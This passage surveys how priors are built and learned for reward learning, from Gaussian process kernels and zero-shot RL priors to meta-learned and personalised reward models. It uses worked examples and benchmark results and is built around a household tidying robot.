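A Gaussian process is a more flexible way to state that similar outcomes have similar value. Under such a prior, the rewards of any set of states follow a joint Gaussian distribution. A formula called the kernel gives the covariance between the rewards of any two states. Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, used

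k(x, y) = β × exp(−½ Σ λᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²)

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the values of feature i in the two states, β is the overall variance and λᵢ is the weight of that feature. Suppose that only one feature has any weight, with λ = 1. Two states that differ by 1 on it have a correlation of 0.61, and two that differ by 3 have a correlation of 0.01. If λ = 0, the feature has no effect on reward at all. The designer doesn't have to set these weights, because the program fits them to the demonstrations together with the rewards. The hand-written part is the list of features and the claim that reward varies smoothly with them. (Some researchers build the kernel from people's own judgements of similarity.)

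A smoothness assumption fails where value changes suddenly. A glass five centimetres from the edge of a table is worth about as much as one three centimetres from it, but a glass two centimetres past the edge falls to the floor. Levine and colleagues handled this with a warped kernel, which stretches one part of a feature's range and compresses the rest, so that reward can change quickly in the stretched part and hardly at all elsewhere. The program has to find which part to stretch and can get stuck on a wrong one, so they ran it from several starting points.

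Levine and colleagues tested the Gaussian process method on a grid of 32 by 32 cells containing coloured objects. The true reward was positive where objects of two particular colours were both nearby, negative near one of them alone and zero elsewhere, which no weighted sum of distances can express. From 16 demonstrations of eight steps each, the method learned rewards that worked as well as the true ones, even on new grids. In a driving simulator, people demonstrated driving fast except near police vehicles, and the method again recovered the rule more accurately than earlier methods. Levine and colleagues say they chose these tasks to be hard for methods that use weighted sums, and that the older methods should do about as well given the right features.

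### Soft assumptions about structure

A designer can also add an assumption as a penalty during training instead of writing a distribution. *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2022) does this in a framework called PRIOR ("PRIor Over Rewards"), which fits a reward model to comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula and adds two penalties. The first pushes the reward model to give larger rewards to the states that most influence a trained network's prediction of where a sequence of states will end. The second concentrates reward on the states that influence another trained network's prediction of which of two sequences the person preferred.

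The test was an 8 by 8 grid in which the agent had to walk from one corner to the opposite one. The teacher was a program that never made a mistake. PRIOR needed 40 comparisons to recover a suitable reward function and a policy that reached the goal, while PEBBLE, the method it builds on, needed 96. The claim that the framework halves the feedback is based on this result.

Another of Verma and Metcalf's experiments suggests that a far simpler prior could have provided much of the benefit. The true reward was negative everywhere, to make the agent hurry, and PEBBLE's main failure was to learn positive rewards. When they forced all rewards to lie between −1 and 0, both methods found the optimal policy, although PRIOR still reproduced the shape of the reward better.

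The first penalty also depends on Verma and Metcalf's definition of important states as those the agent visits often, which they use the prediction network to find. This definition suits walking across a grid better than tidying a house. A tidying robot is often crossing the carpet and rarely in a state where a glass has just broken, but the owner cares more about the broken glass.

### Priors for an agent that must be ready for anything

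A behavioural foundation model needs a prior for a different purpose. It learns a large family of policies from recorded movements, without any reward function. When someone later supplies a reward function r, the model converts it into a task code z, which is a short list of numbers, and runs the matching policy. Researchers call this zero-shot reinforcement learning because the agent does no further training on the new task. A code of, say, fifty numbers can't distinguish all possible reward functions, so some must share a policy. Which ones should share depends on how likely each task is to come up, and the prior specifies this.

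In *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, Ollivier (2025) proposed deliberately uninformative priors. An earlier method used reward functions produced by random neural networks, and Ollivier points out that nobody knows how sensitive the results are to that choice. His priors use only the recorded data. ρ(s) denotes the share of the data in which the environment is in state s.

The white-noise prior gives a reward function the probability density

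β(r) ∝ exp(−½ × average of r(s)²)

with the average taken over the data. This is Ramachandran and Amir's independent Gaussian with one difference. The variance at each state is 1/ρ(s), so states that rarely occur in the data tend to get more extreme rewards.

The Dirichlet prior adds smoothness over time. It replaces the average of r(s)² with

average of (r(s) − r(s′))² + α × average of r(s)²

where s′ is the state that follows s in the data and α is a small positive number. The first term is small if reward changes little from one moment to the next. Imagine a long corridor in which the reward is +1 everywhere, and another in which it alternates between +1 and −1 at every step. White noise makes the two equally probable. Under the Dirichlet prior the alternating corridor is about seven times less probable, because each step changes the reward by 2 and exp(−½ × 2²) is 0.14.

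The random-goal prior picks one state from the data and puts all the reward there. The reward is 1/ρ(s), which keeps the average at 1. Without this scaling, the prior would be useless in a continuous space, where the chance of landing on one exact point is zero.

The scattered prior picks several goals and gives each a random weight, which may be negative. With one goal of weight 1, it is the random-goal prior. With Gaussian weights and suitable scaling, it approaches white noise as the number of goals grows.

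| Prior | Assumption about the task | Behaviour it favours |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | The value of one state reveals nothing about any other | Going to one of a few fixed states and staying there |
| Dirichlet | States that follow one another have similar value | The same, with the fixed states far apart |
| Random goal | Only one outcome matters | Reaching any state on request |
| Scattered goals | A few outcomes matter, some good and some bad | Seeking some states and avoiding others |

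### From prior to training objective

Ollivier's objective is the average result over tasks from the prior. The training loss is

loss = −E[V(r, π_z)], with r drawn from the prior β and z = Φ(r)

where Φ is the rule that turns a reward function into a code, π_z is the policy for that code, and V(r, π_z) is the total reward that the policy earns when r is the true reward function. Computing this directly looks hopeless, since a white-noise reward function on a continuous space has infinitely many independent values. Ollivier removes the difficulty in three steps.

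The total reward of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards of the states it visits. If many reward functions share the code z, the policy's average result over all of them is therefore its result on their average, r_z, and the best policy for z is the one that is optimal for r_z. (Ramachandran and Amir had proved the same fact about a posterior, that the best policy on average is the optimal one for the mean reward.)

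Next, suppose the code z holds the weights found by fitting the reward with a weighted sum of d learned features φ(s) by least squares. Under the white-noise prior, the average reward function for that code is the fitted reward, z·φ(s). Other Gaussian priors give the same result if the fit uses their own measure of distance between reward functions.

The loss then becomes, up to a constant factor,

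loss = −E[z·φ(s)]

with z drawn from a Gaussian distribution and s drawn from the states that π_z visits. No reward function appears in it any more. Training repeats a short cycle in which the program draws a code z, improves π_z for the reward z·φ, estimates which states the policy visits, and adjusts the features to raise z·φ in those states. An older method named VISR, which its designers derived from a different principle, follows almost exactly this cycle, so it had been training for white-noise tasks all along.

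For goal priors, the program draws the goals, and the loss adds up how often the policy visits each goal, multiplied by that goal's weight. The loss for a mixture of priors is the mixture of their losses, so the program can pick one of the priors at random at each training step.

A drawback of this cycle is that features become large in the states the policies already visit, and the policies then favor those states even more. Ollivier worked out the extreme case where the code is a single number and the agent can reach any state and stay there. Under any Gaussian prior, the best possible feature is zero everywhere except at two states. The agent checks the reward at those two states and goes to the better one.

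A small calculation for white noise shows why this is optimal. Suppose every state's reward has a standard deviation of 1. If the code compares two single states, the agent goes to the better one and earns 0.56 on average. If it compares the average of ten states with the average of ten others, the agent can choose the better group but not the best state within it, and it earns only 0.18. Averaging over many states wastes information when their rewards are independent. With the Dirichlet prior, the only change is that the two states are farther apart, because comparing neighbours would reveal little.

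Goal priors have the opposite effect, because a feature that is zero almost everywhere would miss almost every goal. Ollivier concludes that a mixture of priors might work best, but says it is unknown how much this would reduce the narrowness. His paper contains proofs and algorithms but no experiments.

### Finding the task at test time

Most behavioural foundation models identify a new task with the same least-squares fit. Someone labels a sample of states with their rewards, and the program finds the weights z that minimise the average of (r(s) − z·φ(s))². This takes little computation but many labels. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) gives 50,000 as the usual number.

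Their method, OpTI-BFM, has the agent collect its own labels while it acts. After every step it refits z to the rewards it has received so far and computes an ellipsoid of codes that remain plausible. It then picks the code with the highest value of

estimated return + β × uncertainty about that return

and follows the corresponding policy for one step. The bonus for uncertainty sends the agent to places where the reward might be high, and the visit either confirms this or rules it out. If the features are perfect, total regret over n episodes grows roughly as d√n. If they can't express the true reward exactly, the bound contains a further term that grows in proportion to n, so the agent may never stop losing reward.

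Rupf and colleagues tested the method on twelve tasks with three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker, a "cheetah" and a four-legged robot. Within five episodes, or 5,000 steps with one label each, it matched the policy obtained from 50,000 labels. A variant that requests a label only when it would shrink the ellipsoid enough needed about a tenth as many labels on the easier tasks. They also tried Thompson sampling, which did clearly worse on the cheetah but avoids the search for the most promising code.

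The prior in these experiments is a Gaussian centred on zero and contains very little information. With the settings that Rupf and colleagues used, it is equivalent to fifty invented labels, one along each feature axis, each with a reward of zero. Nearly all the agent's information about the task therefore comes from the 5,000 real labels, which a simulator supplied. A person who took four seconds over each label, about the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, would need about five and a half hours to provide them.

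Another weakness of least squares is that it counts errors in all labelled states equally. If only a few states have a high reward, the fit can be good on average and still rank a worthless state above the goal, and the agent will go to the wrong place. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) set out to correct this in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*. They proved that the reward lost is at most the largest error in the fitted reward multiplied by the difference between where the chosen policy goes and where the best policy goes. A badly fitted reward therefore does no harm if the agent still goes where the best policy would.

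Their correction, BLS, starts from the least-squares code. It splits the labelled states into a high-reward and a low-reward group, then adjusts the code in 500 small steps to widen the gap between the groups' fitted rewards. A second term, with weight λ, keeps the fitted rewards close to the original ones. The adjustment takes about a second.

| Benchmark | Labels per task | Least squares | BLS |
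|---|---|---|---|
| OGBench, 9 navigation and manipulation domains (success rate) | 10,000 | 28.7% | 35.1% |
| DeepMind Control Suite, 20 movement tasks (average return) | 10,000 | 563 | 619 |
| HumEnv, 45 tasks with a simulated humanoid (share of expert's return) | 50,000 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The first two rows average over several ways of learning the features, and the third over five trained models. On OGBench, BLS also beat two methods that practise on each task for 20 episodes, which reached 20.8% and 27.7%. The agents still failed at most of these tasks, and on one that requires moving two cubes, the success rate rose only from 2% to 7%.

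Ollivier's analysis helps explain the pattern. Acting on the least-squares fit is the best policy on average under a white-noise prior, but not in general if the task is to reach a single goal. Consistent with this, Tu and colleagues found larger gains on tasks with sparse rewards, which need a small λ, than on tasks with a reward at every step, which need a large one. Whoever sets λ therefore has to guess which kind of task the agent will face, and that guess is itself a hand-written prior.

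### Do these priors resemble anything people want?

Ollivier's priors describe human wishes poorly. Each of his Gaussian priors is symmetric around zero, so any reward function is as probable as its negative. Before any feedback, a robot with such a prior assigns equal probability to an owner who wants every glass smashed and one who wants every glass kept safe. The random-goal prior describes an owner who cares about one outcome and is indifferent to everything that happens on the way there. But most of what people want from a tidying robot is for many things to stay as they are.

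The Dirichlet prior seems a better fit, since the value of a state in a house usually changes little from one moment to the next. But it treats two states as close when one often follows the other in the data. If the data come from a robot that often breaks glasses, the prior treats whole and broken glasses as close and makes their values similar.

Ollivier argues that a mixture of uninformative priors has the best chance of covering tasks nobody can foresee, and that the features still become meaningful because they depend on how the environment works. He doesn't present these formulas as a theory of human preferences, and he grants that the narrow behaviour under Gaussian priors may reflect a mismatch with the rewards people find interesting. His defence is reasonable for training, because a model trained on arbitrary tasks may well have thousands of policies that include one for carrying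 glasses one at a time, and it doesn't matter if most of the others would never be useful.

The case for starting from the same prior is much weaker when a particular owner is waiting for the agent to learn their preferences. The way the prior divides probability among preferences then matters, because any label used to rule out an owner who likes broken glass is wasted. A designer can use a different prior at this stage. Rupf and colleagues gave their agent a few labelled states before it began to act, and its early performance rose quickly with the number of labelled states. A designer could also centre the starting Gaussian on a code that suits most households and give each preference its own variance.

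A prior over the code is hard to write by hand because the axes are features that a network has learned, and none of them is labelled "breakage". The designer of an adventure game can state by hand that a locked door stops mattering once the treasure is gone. But with fifty unlabelled axes, the practical way to find the centre and the variances is to fit them to tasks from earlier households.

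## Can a prior be learned from earlier tasks?

An agent that has worked on earlier tasks can fit its prior to them. Suppose the tidying robot knows that five earlier owners value care at 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8 on the scale from 0 to 10. The best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 7 and a variance of 0.4. If a new owner's ratings have a standard deviation of 2, this prior carries as much weight as 4/0.4, or ten, ratings. But five owners are too few to make the prior reliable. A sixth owner with a value of 3 would raise the variance to 2.6 and reduce the prior's weight to less than two ratings.

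Statisticians call this method empirical Bayes. In practice the robot has only noisy feedback from each owner, so fitting the prior requires averaging over all the values that owner might have. This averaging is rarely feasible for a neural network, so model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) uses one estimate per task instead, as Grant and colleagues explain.

### Model-agnostic meta-learning

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, train a set of starting weights θ that all tasks share. The program draws a batch of training tasks. For each task i, it measures the loss Lᵢ on a few examples and takes one small step that reduces it:

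θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

This is the inner update, and α is its step size. The program then tests each set of adapted weights θᵢ′ on fresh examples from the same task and adjusts the starting weights:

θ ← θ − β∇ Σ Lᵢ(θᵢ′)

This outer update computes the loss using the adapted weights but takes the gradient with respect to the starting weights, θ. Training therefore favours starting weights that perform well after one step, even if they perform badly before it. The exact gradient requires second derivatives. When Finn and colleagues left these out, accuracy on an image benchmark with one example per class fell only from 48.7% to 48.1%, and the network computation ran about a third faster.

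A case with a single weight shows why the result acts as a prior. Let θ be the robot's estimate of how much its owner values care, and let the loss be half the average squared error on n ratings with average ȳ. One inner step gives

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αȳ

This is the same kind of weighted average as the Gaussian estimate, with θ as the prior mean. The outer update moves θ to the average of the training households. If it also adjusts α, α settles at n/(k + n), the weight that the ratings get under a prior worth k ratings.

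Grant and colleagues showed that, for any linear regression, a fixed number of gradient steps from θ gives the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior centred on θ. The prior's width depends on the step size, the number of steps and the data. In the example, one step with α = 0.5 leaves half the weight on the starting point, and three steps leave an eighth. One step still leaves half the weight there after forty ratings, whereas an ordinary prior worth four ratings would have only 9% of the weight. The correspondence is only approximate for deep networks.

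Finn and colleagues first tested MAML on sine waves of varying amplitude and phase. After training, the network could fit a new wave from five points, even when all five lay in one half of the input range. A network trained in the ordinary way on all the waves at once could not, because the waves have different outputs for the same input and it had learned a compromise between them.

The same contrast appeared in control tasks, where a simulated cheetah and a four-legged "ant" had to run at a particular speed or direction. MAML policies adapted well within two or three updates, each based on 20 or 40 trial runs. Ordinary pretraining on all the tasks was sometimes worse than starting from random weights. These agents received the true reward on each new task, so their starting weights served as a prior over policies.

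### A prior over intent

Applying the same procedure to a reward model can give a prior over rewards. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019) did this with demonstrations in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They designed their method, MandRIL, to infer the rewards of new tasks from very few demonstrations. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, among others, had already shared a prior across several demonstrators.

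The method assumes that a demonstrator follows a path with probability proportional to the exponential of the path's total reward. The inner update calculates how often an agent pursuing the current reward would visit each state, then raises the reward where the demonstrator goes more often and lowers it where they go less often. The outer update adjusts the starting weights so that the adapted reward makes a separate set of demonstrations more probable. Each update requires solving a planning problem with known dynamics, which is practical in small grid worlds but much harder for a robot arm.

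One test, SpriteWorld, used aerial images of terrain with three objects, one of them the goal and the others obstacles. The demonstrator also preferred dirt to grass. After training on 1,000 such tasks, MandRIL was given demonstrations of a new task in one layout, and Xu and colleagues tested the inferred reward in a different layout. MandRIL did well with fewer than ten demonstrations, while a reward model trained from scratch needed 20 or more to match it.

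The other test took place in simulated houses, with 1,004 training tasks and five demonstrations for each new task. The agent had to either find an object or location, or pick up an object and carry it somewhere. The table shows success rates on new tasks in familiar houses.

| Reward model | Find | Pick up and carry |
|---|---|---|
| MandRIL before any demonstrations | 35.3% | 6.0% |
| Ordinary pretraining, then five demonstrations | 83.7% | 37.3% |
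| From scratch, five demonstrations | 87.9% | 42.4% |
| MandRIL, five demonstrations | 90.7% | 52.3% |

The prior helped most on the harder task but was of little use before demonstrations were available. Xu and colleagues also report an overall success rate of 77.3% for MandRIL, but weighting its two rates in the table by the task mix inferred from the other methods' totals gives about 72%.

### Pretraining on comparisons

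Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, applied MAML to reward models trained on comparisons. They used Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm handles household objects. Pretraining covered ten tasks in 25 variations each, with 6,000 comparisons per variation. On a new task, the program selects pairs of clips for comparison on which three copies of the reward model disagree. After each new batch of comparisons, it resets the reward model to the pretrained weights and adapts it to all the comparisons collected for that task.

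On six new tasks, the method used between 200 comparisons (for closing a window or a door) and 2,500 (for sweeping an object into a hole). For each task, this was a twentieth of the number used by PEBBLE, which learns each reward model from scratch. On every task except pressing a button, the agents still ended up performing as well as agents trained on the true reward.

Pretraining took 1.5 million comparisons, all labelled by a program with access to the true rewards. The method saved about 15,500 comparisons per new task, so if people had to label the pretraining comparisons, it would reduce the total number of human labels only after about 97 new tasks. The method therefore makes sense when pretraining needs no new human labels or when the robot will face a great many tasks.

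Hejna and Sadigh also ran trials with people. One expert user trained agents on four tasks with 36 to 100 comparisons each, in sessions of 22 minutes to about an hour. Three more users tried a simple reaching task with 48 comparisons. On that task, all four users got better results with their method than with PEBBLE, although performance fell when fewer than 75% of a user's answers agreed with the true reward. The clips that the reward models disagreed about often looked identical to a person, so Hejna and Sadigh let users skip questions and chose half of the questions in the Meta-World trials at random. Pretraining also made the clips easier to tell apart, because the arm soon began to touch objects.

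Policies trained in simulation with artificial answers also worked better than PEBBLE's on a real arm. In the reaching task, the arm stopped on average about 6 centimetres from the target, compared with 10 to 13 for PEBBLE. All of these averages exceed the 2.5 centimetres that Hejna and Sadigh had set as the limit for success.

### Learning from comparisons without changing the weights

MAML still has to retrain the network on each new task. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, can take the new task's comparisons as input and adapt without changing its weights. Dong, He and colleagues (2026) train a transformer policy this way in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*. The policy, T(a | s, D), gives the probability of action a in state s given the comparisons D.

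Their main method, ICPO, learns from judgements about single actions. For each training comparison it maximises

log σ(β × (log T(a⁺ | s, D) − λ log T(a⁻ | s, D)))

where a⁺ is the preferred action, a⁻ is the other one, σ is the S-shaped curve of the Bradley–Terry model and β is a scale factor. The formula comes from a two-stage procedure that would first fit a score for every action and then train a policy to choose high-scoring actions without straying too far from random behaviour. The best such policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(score/β). The scores therefore follow from the policy's own probabilities, and one network can do both jobs. Setting λ below 1 puts more emphasis on making preferred actions likely. Otherwise the network could satisfy the comparisons by spreading its probability over many other poor actions.

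Another method, ICRG, handles comparisons of whole trajectories. It trains a transformer to estimate rewards that agree with the comparisons, then uses these estimates to train an ordinary in-context policy.

Dong and colleagues explain why this kind of training can work by comparing it to Thompson sampling. The transformer in effect samples from a posterior over tasks, and its prior is the mix of tasks in the training data. However, the proof they cite is for DPT, an older method that trains on optimal actions and receives real rewards, so the comparison is only an analogy for ICPO.

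The experiments used DarkRoom, a 10 by 10 grid with a hidden goal, and a Meta-World problem in which a robot arm reaches for a target. DarkRoom was split into 80 training tasks and 20 test tasks, and the reaching problem into 45 and 5. A formula based on the hidden reward produced all the labels, up to 8 million for ICPO in DarkRoom. The baselines were DPT and an agent trained from scratch with true rewards for 1,000 episodes per task.

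In DarkRoom, ICPO matched DPT when the comparisons came from good behaviour and did worse otherwise. On the arm task, it consistently beat DPT. ICRG did worse than ICPO but clearly beat the agent trained from scratch.

The agents received at most three trajectories from each new task, but even one can provide a lot of feedback. For ICPO, a single trajectory contains up to 100 comparisons in DarkRoom and 150 on the arm task. ICRG receives only one comparison, but its trajectories came from policies that were already partly successful at the new task, so the paths reveal something about the goal. The arm results are also in doubt because the task description lists the target's position among the agent's observations. If the agent does observe it, the arm could find the target without any comparisons.

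A third test involves no movement. After training on 100,000 similar problems, ICPO had to find the best of 20 options within 200 comparisons. Its regret fell much faster than that of Double Thompson Sampling, a strong algorithm for such problems. The 20 options form 190 pairs, so 200 comparisons allow about one per pair. Double Thompson Sampling keeps a separate record for each pair, while ICPO had learned from the earlier problems which options tend to be good together. This is a clear benefit of a learned prior, although an algorithm that used the shared features would have been a fairer comparison.

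### Using old preferences with no new labels

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PrefO2O*, go further and use no human feedback on the new task. They start with 100 human comparisons on each of a few old tasks, usually three. One network turns each trajectory into a short code, and the difference between two codes represents a comparison. A second network compresses these differences into a shared "preference space". It is trained to predict which trajectory the person chose and to give every task a similar spread of points, so that a comparison's position depends on the preference and not on the task it came from. A reward model learns from the same codes.

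The robot starts the new task with this reward model and practises. The program places pairs of its new trajectories in the preference space and matches them to old pairs with optimal transport, a method for matching two sets of points with the least total distance. The labels of the matched old pairs determine each new pair's label. If old pairs in which the first trajectory was preferred make up 70% of a match, the program labels the new pair "first is better" with a confidence of 0.7. It lowers this confidence when the new pair lies far from the old data.

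Wang and colleagues tested five Meta-World tasks, two tasks from another simulated manipulation benchmark and one walking task. They compared PrefO2O with several alternatives:

| Method | Information about the new task |
|---|---|
| PrefO2O | No labels |
| PEARL, which matches raw movements instead of codes | No labels |
| RL-VLM-F | Labels from GPT-4o, which compares images |
| Hejna and Sadigh's method | 100 human labels |
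| PEBBLE-style learning from scratch | Labels computed from the true reward |
| Standard reinforcement learning | The true reward itself |

PrefO2O beat the first three alternatives on every task and matched or exceeded the last two. Hejna and Sadigh's method did poorly, which is unsurprising because it was pretrained on a few hundred labels instead of 1.5 million. On a real arm, PrefO2O stacked cubes in 7 of 10 trials and moved an object into a container in 6 of 10, while PEARL succeeded in 2 and 1, respectively. The difference of 13 successes to 3 in 20 trials would be hard to explain by chance, even with so few trials.

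With no labels from the new task, the robot relies entirely on preferences that the old and new tasks share. Wang and colleagues found that positions in the preference space varied with how steadily the arm approached the object, how direct its path was and, more weakly, how smoothly it moved. Nearly everyone wants these things. But if one owner wants a drawer open and another wants it closed, their robots collect the same unlabelled trajectories and get the same labels. This problem didn't arise in the Meta-World test tasks, because each object had only one desired outcome. The tidying robot could learn to carry glasses smoothly this way, but not whether its new owner prefers care or speed.

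### When the new task is unlike the old ones

All these methods assume that the new task resembles the old ones. MAML, MandRIL and Hejna and Sadigh's method assume it comes from the same distribution as the training tasks, and Dong and colleagues state the same assumption in a footnote. Wang and colleagues require only that the tasks come from a "related domain family", such as robotic manipulation.

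Xu and colleagues tested MandRIL on unfamiliar objects and houses. In SpriteWorld, it still beat every alternative when the objects were new. In new houses, it succeeded at picking up and carrying objects 56.3% of the time, compared with 48.1% for learning from scratch. That gain of 8 percentage points was slightly smaller than the 10-point gain in familiar houses. For finding things, the gain shrank from 3 points to 1. The new houses were only mildly different, since they contained the same classes of object and the agent had the same two kinds of task.

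Hejna and Sadigh found a case where the prior hindered learning. A robot can close a door by slamming its arm into it, and in the trial with a human user, PEBBLE, which learns its reward model from scratch, made real progress on this task. The pretrained reward model instead rewarded grasping the handle first, as earlier tasks had required. Hejna and Sadigh expect learning from scratch to work better when a new task is very different from the earlier ones, but they did not measure how different it must be.

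In their test with 20 options, Dong and colleagues changed how the comparisons were collected, and ICPO still did well. But the problems came from the same distribution as before, so the experiment did not test ICPO on unfamiliar tasks.

When Wang and colleagues took the old preferences from a different robot arm, PrefO2O's performance fell by 5 to 15 percentage points, while PEARL's labels became far less accurate. They report a similar collapse for RL-VLM-F, which is puzzling because that method labels images of the new task and uses no old tasks. When there was only one old task to learn from, results depended heavily on which task it was. Wang and colleagues leave open what happens when people judge the new task by a criterion that none of the old tasks involved.

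The new tasks in these experiments involved new goals, objects, houses or robot bodies, but never a person whose preferences conflicted with those reflected in the training labels. To prepare an agent for such a person, its designers would have to treat each person in the training data as a separate task.

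## Can a prior be learned from other people?

If each person counts as a separate task, records of earlier users can provide a prior for the next user. The tidying robot has no feedback yet from a new owner (a cold start), but its manufacturer may know what a thousand earlier owners wanted.

### Hierarchical Bayes

The standard model for this, hierarchical Bayes, has two levels. At the lower level, person i has a list of reward weights wᵢ, and their answers depend on those weights through a likelihood such as the Bradley–Terry model. At the upper level, the weights come from a population distribution, usually a Gaussian:

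wᵢ ~ N(μ, Σ)

The mean μ describes the average person. The covariance Σ records how much people differ on each weight and which weights tend to rise or fall together. As in empirical Bayes, the program fits μ and Σ to earlier people's answers and uses the result as the newcomer's prior.

The fit has to separate real differences between people from noise. If each earlier owner gave one rating with a noise variance of 4, and the ratings have a variance of 8 across owners, then the owners' true values have a variance of only 4. A fully Bayesian version also puts a prior on μ and Σ, which matters when there are few earlier people.

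The covariance lets one answer change the robot's belief about a question it never asked. Suppose owners differ in how much they value care and quiet, both on a scale from 0 to 10. Each trait has a mean of 5 and a variance of 4 across households, and the correlation between them is 0.6, which makes their covariance 2.4. Ratings again have a noise variance of 4. If a new owner rates care at 9, the robot updates each trait by the rule

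new estimate = 5 + (covariance with care) / (4 + 4) × (9 − 5)

The covariance of care with itself is its variance, 4, so the estimate for care rises to 7. The estimate for quiet also rises, to 6.2, although nobody asked about it. With a correlation of zero, the estimate for quiet would have stayed at 5, and with a correlation of −0.6 it would have fallen to 3.8.

The correlation limits how much this indirect evidence can help. The rating for care lowers the variance for quiet from 4 to 3.28, which means it provides about a fifth as much information about quiet as a direct rating would. Even if the robot knew exactly how much the owner valued care, the variance for quiet would be 2.56, whereas one direct rating would lower it to 2. If the correlation were 0.9, exact knowledge about care would lower the variance for quiet more than four direct ratings would.

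Σ also has many entries to fit, with 55 variances and covariances for ten traits and 500,500 for a thousand. Methods for language models therefore use a few dimensions to describe how people differ.

### Shared reward features

Three methods from 2025 do this in the same way, and their designers arrived at it independently. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, call their method PReF. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, named theirs after low-rank reward modelling, and Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, call theirs the Reward Feature Model. In all three, a person's reward for answer y to prompt x is a weighted sum of d features that everyone shares:

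rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁ × φ₁(x, y) + … + wᵢd × φd(x, y)

A neural network learns the features φ together with the weights of every person in the training data. The only extra information it needs is a label showing who made each comparison. When a newcomer arrives, the program freezes the features and fits only that person's d weights, using

P(A preferred to B) = σ(w · (φ(A) − φ(B)))

where σ is the S-shaped curve of the Bradley–Terry model. This is an ordinary logistic regression with a handful of unknowns. Suppose one clip beats another by 2 on care and trails it by 1 on speed. An owner with weights of 1 for care and 0.5 for speed would choose it with probability 0.82, and an owner with weights of 0.2 and 1 would choose it with probability 0.35.

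It matters whether the training data labels who made each comparison. Barreto and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on everyone's comparisons together, then refitted only its last layer for each simulated newcomer. The refitted model did no better than one that never adapted, apparently because training on pooled data had lost the features on which people disagree.

The learned features don't come with names. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that many different sets of features give exactly the same predictions, since the weights can undo a mixing of the features. To label each feature, they showed GPT-4 the answers that scored highest and lowest on it, and GPT-4 produced descriptions such as "Informal vs. Formal".

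| Method | Shared features | Comparisons per newcomer | Result with real annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | Little gain beyond 6 | 15 | Volunteers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's 67% of the time |
| LoRe | 2 to 50, chosen by validation | 50 (Reddit summaries); about 4 (PRISM) | 66–67% accuracy; 71% accuracy |
| Reward Feature Model | 32 | 10 to 30 | No test on individuals; about 70% accuracy on simulated users after 10 comparisons |

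The results in the last column measure different things. PReF's 67% (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%) is its win rate against GPT-4o's default answers, as judged by 28 volunteers. Each volunteer made 15 comparisons to train the system and 15 more to test it. The default answers weren't tailored to the average volunteer, so some of the wins may reflect tastes that most of the volunteers shared.

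LoRe's figures show how accurately it predicted which of two answers a person chose. The Reddit data come from 40 annotators who compared summaries of posts. PRISM covers about 1,500 people from 75 countries who rated their own conversations with language models. Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models in place of groups of real people, and their method matched or beat a non-adaptive model in most cases.

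PReF also selects its questions, by finding the combination of weights whose estimate is most uncertain and generating two answers that differ along that combination. With 15 such questions it did as well as with more than 40 random ones, though mostly in tests with simulated annotators. Training PReF requires many people to judge the same pair of answers. PRISM's participants had not done this, so Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to supply the missing judgements.

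Barreto and colleagues also worked out how the error on new people depends on who provides the training data. With m people making n comparisons each, the main term in their bound on the gap between training error and true error is proportional to

√((W/n + B) / m)

where W is the variance of the error within a person and B is the variance between people. More comparisons per person reduce only W's contribution, so the gap never closes unless more people take part. If W is four times B, a thousand comparisons from a thousand people make this term 4.6 times smaller than a hundred comparisons from each of ten people. One comparison is far too little to fit a person's 32 weights, however, so in practice the designer has to compromise.

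### A starting point for the weights

These three methods use data from earlier people mainly to find the features, and less to learn how the weights vary across the population. PReF penalises the square of each weight, which amounts to a Gaussian prior centred on zero instead of on the average person. LoRe requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to one, but treats all combinations that meet these constraints equally.

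*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) learns two base reward functions and a shared starting point for their weights. The starting point serves as the prior mean, which is zero in PReF. The method, meta reward modelling, applies model-agnostic meta-learning with each person as a task. It uses 10% of each person's training comparisons for the inner update and the other 90% for the outer one.

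Cai and colleagues also used the same two datasets to test LoRe and a single reward model shared by everyone. The table shows accuracy on newcomers, along with the results from the original LoRe experiments.

| Data | Experiment | One model for everyone | LoRe | Meta reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | LoRe, 2025 | 60.0% | 66.2% | – |
| Reddit | Cai and colleagues, 2026 | 67.8% | 68.6% | 69.0% |
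| PRISM | LoRe, 2025 | 61.0% | 71.0% | – |
| PRISM | Cai and colleagues, 2026 | 64.2% | 63.1% | 64.9% |

In the re-run, LoRe's advantage over the single model shrinks from 6.2 points to 0.8 on Reddit, and on PRISM LoRe goes from 10 points ahead to slightly behind. The Reddit gap shrank because the single model scored much higher the second time. An off-the-shelf reward model with no further training also scored about five points higher on Reddit, so the two groups probably prepared the data differently. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the 71% for PRISM is weak evidence that four comparisons are enough to personalise a reward model.

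The learned starting point seems to matter when feedback is this scarce. When Cai and colleagues removed the meta-learning and fitted each person's weights independently, accuracy on PRISM newcomers fell from 64.9% to 63.1%, below that of the single model used for everyone. But even with the learned prior, personalisation gained only about one percentage point over that model. A newer base model raised the scores to 69.6% on Reddit and 65.2% on PRISM.

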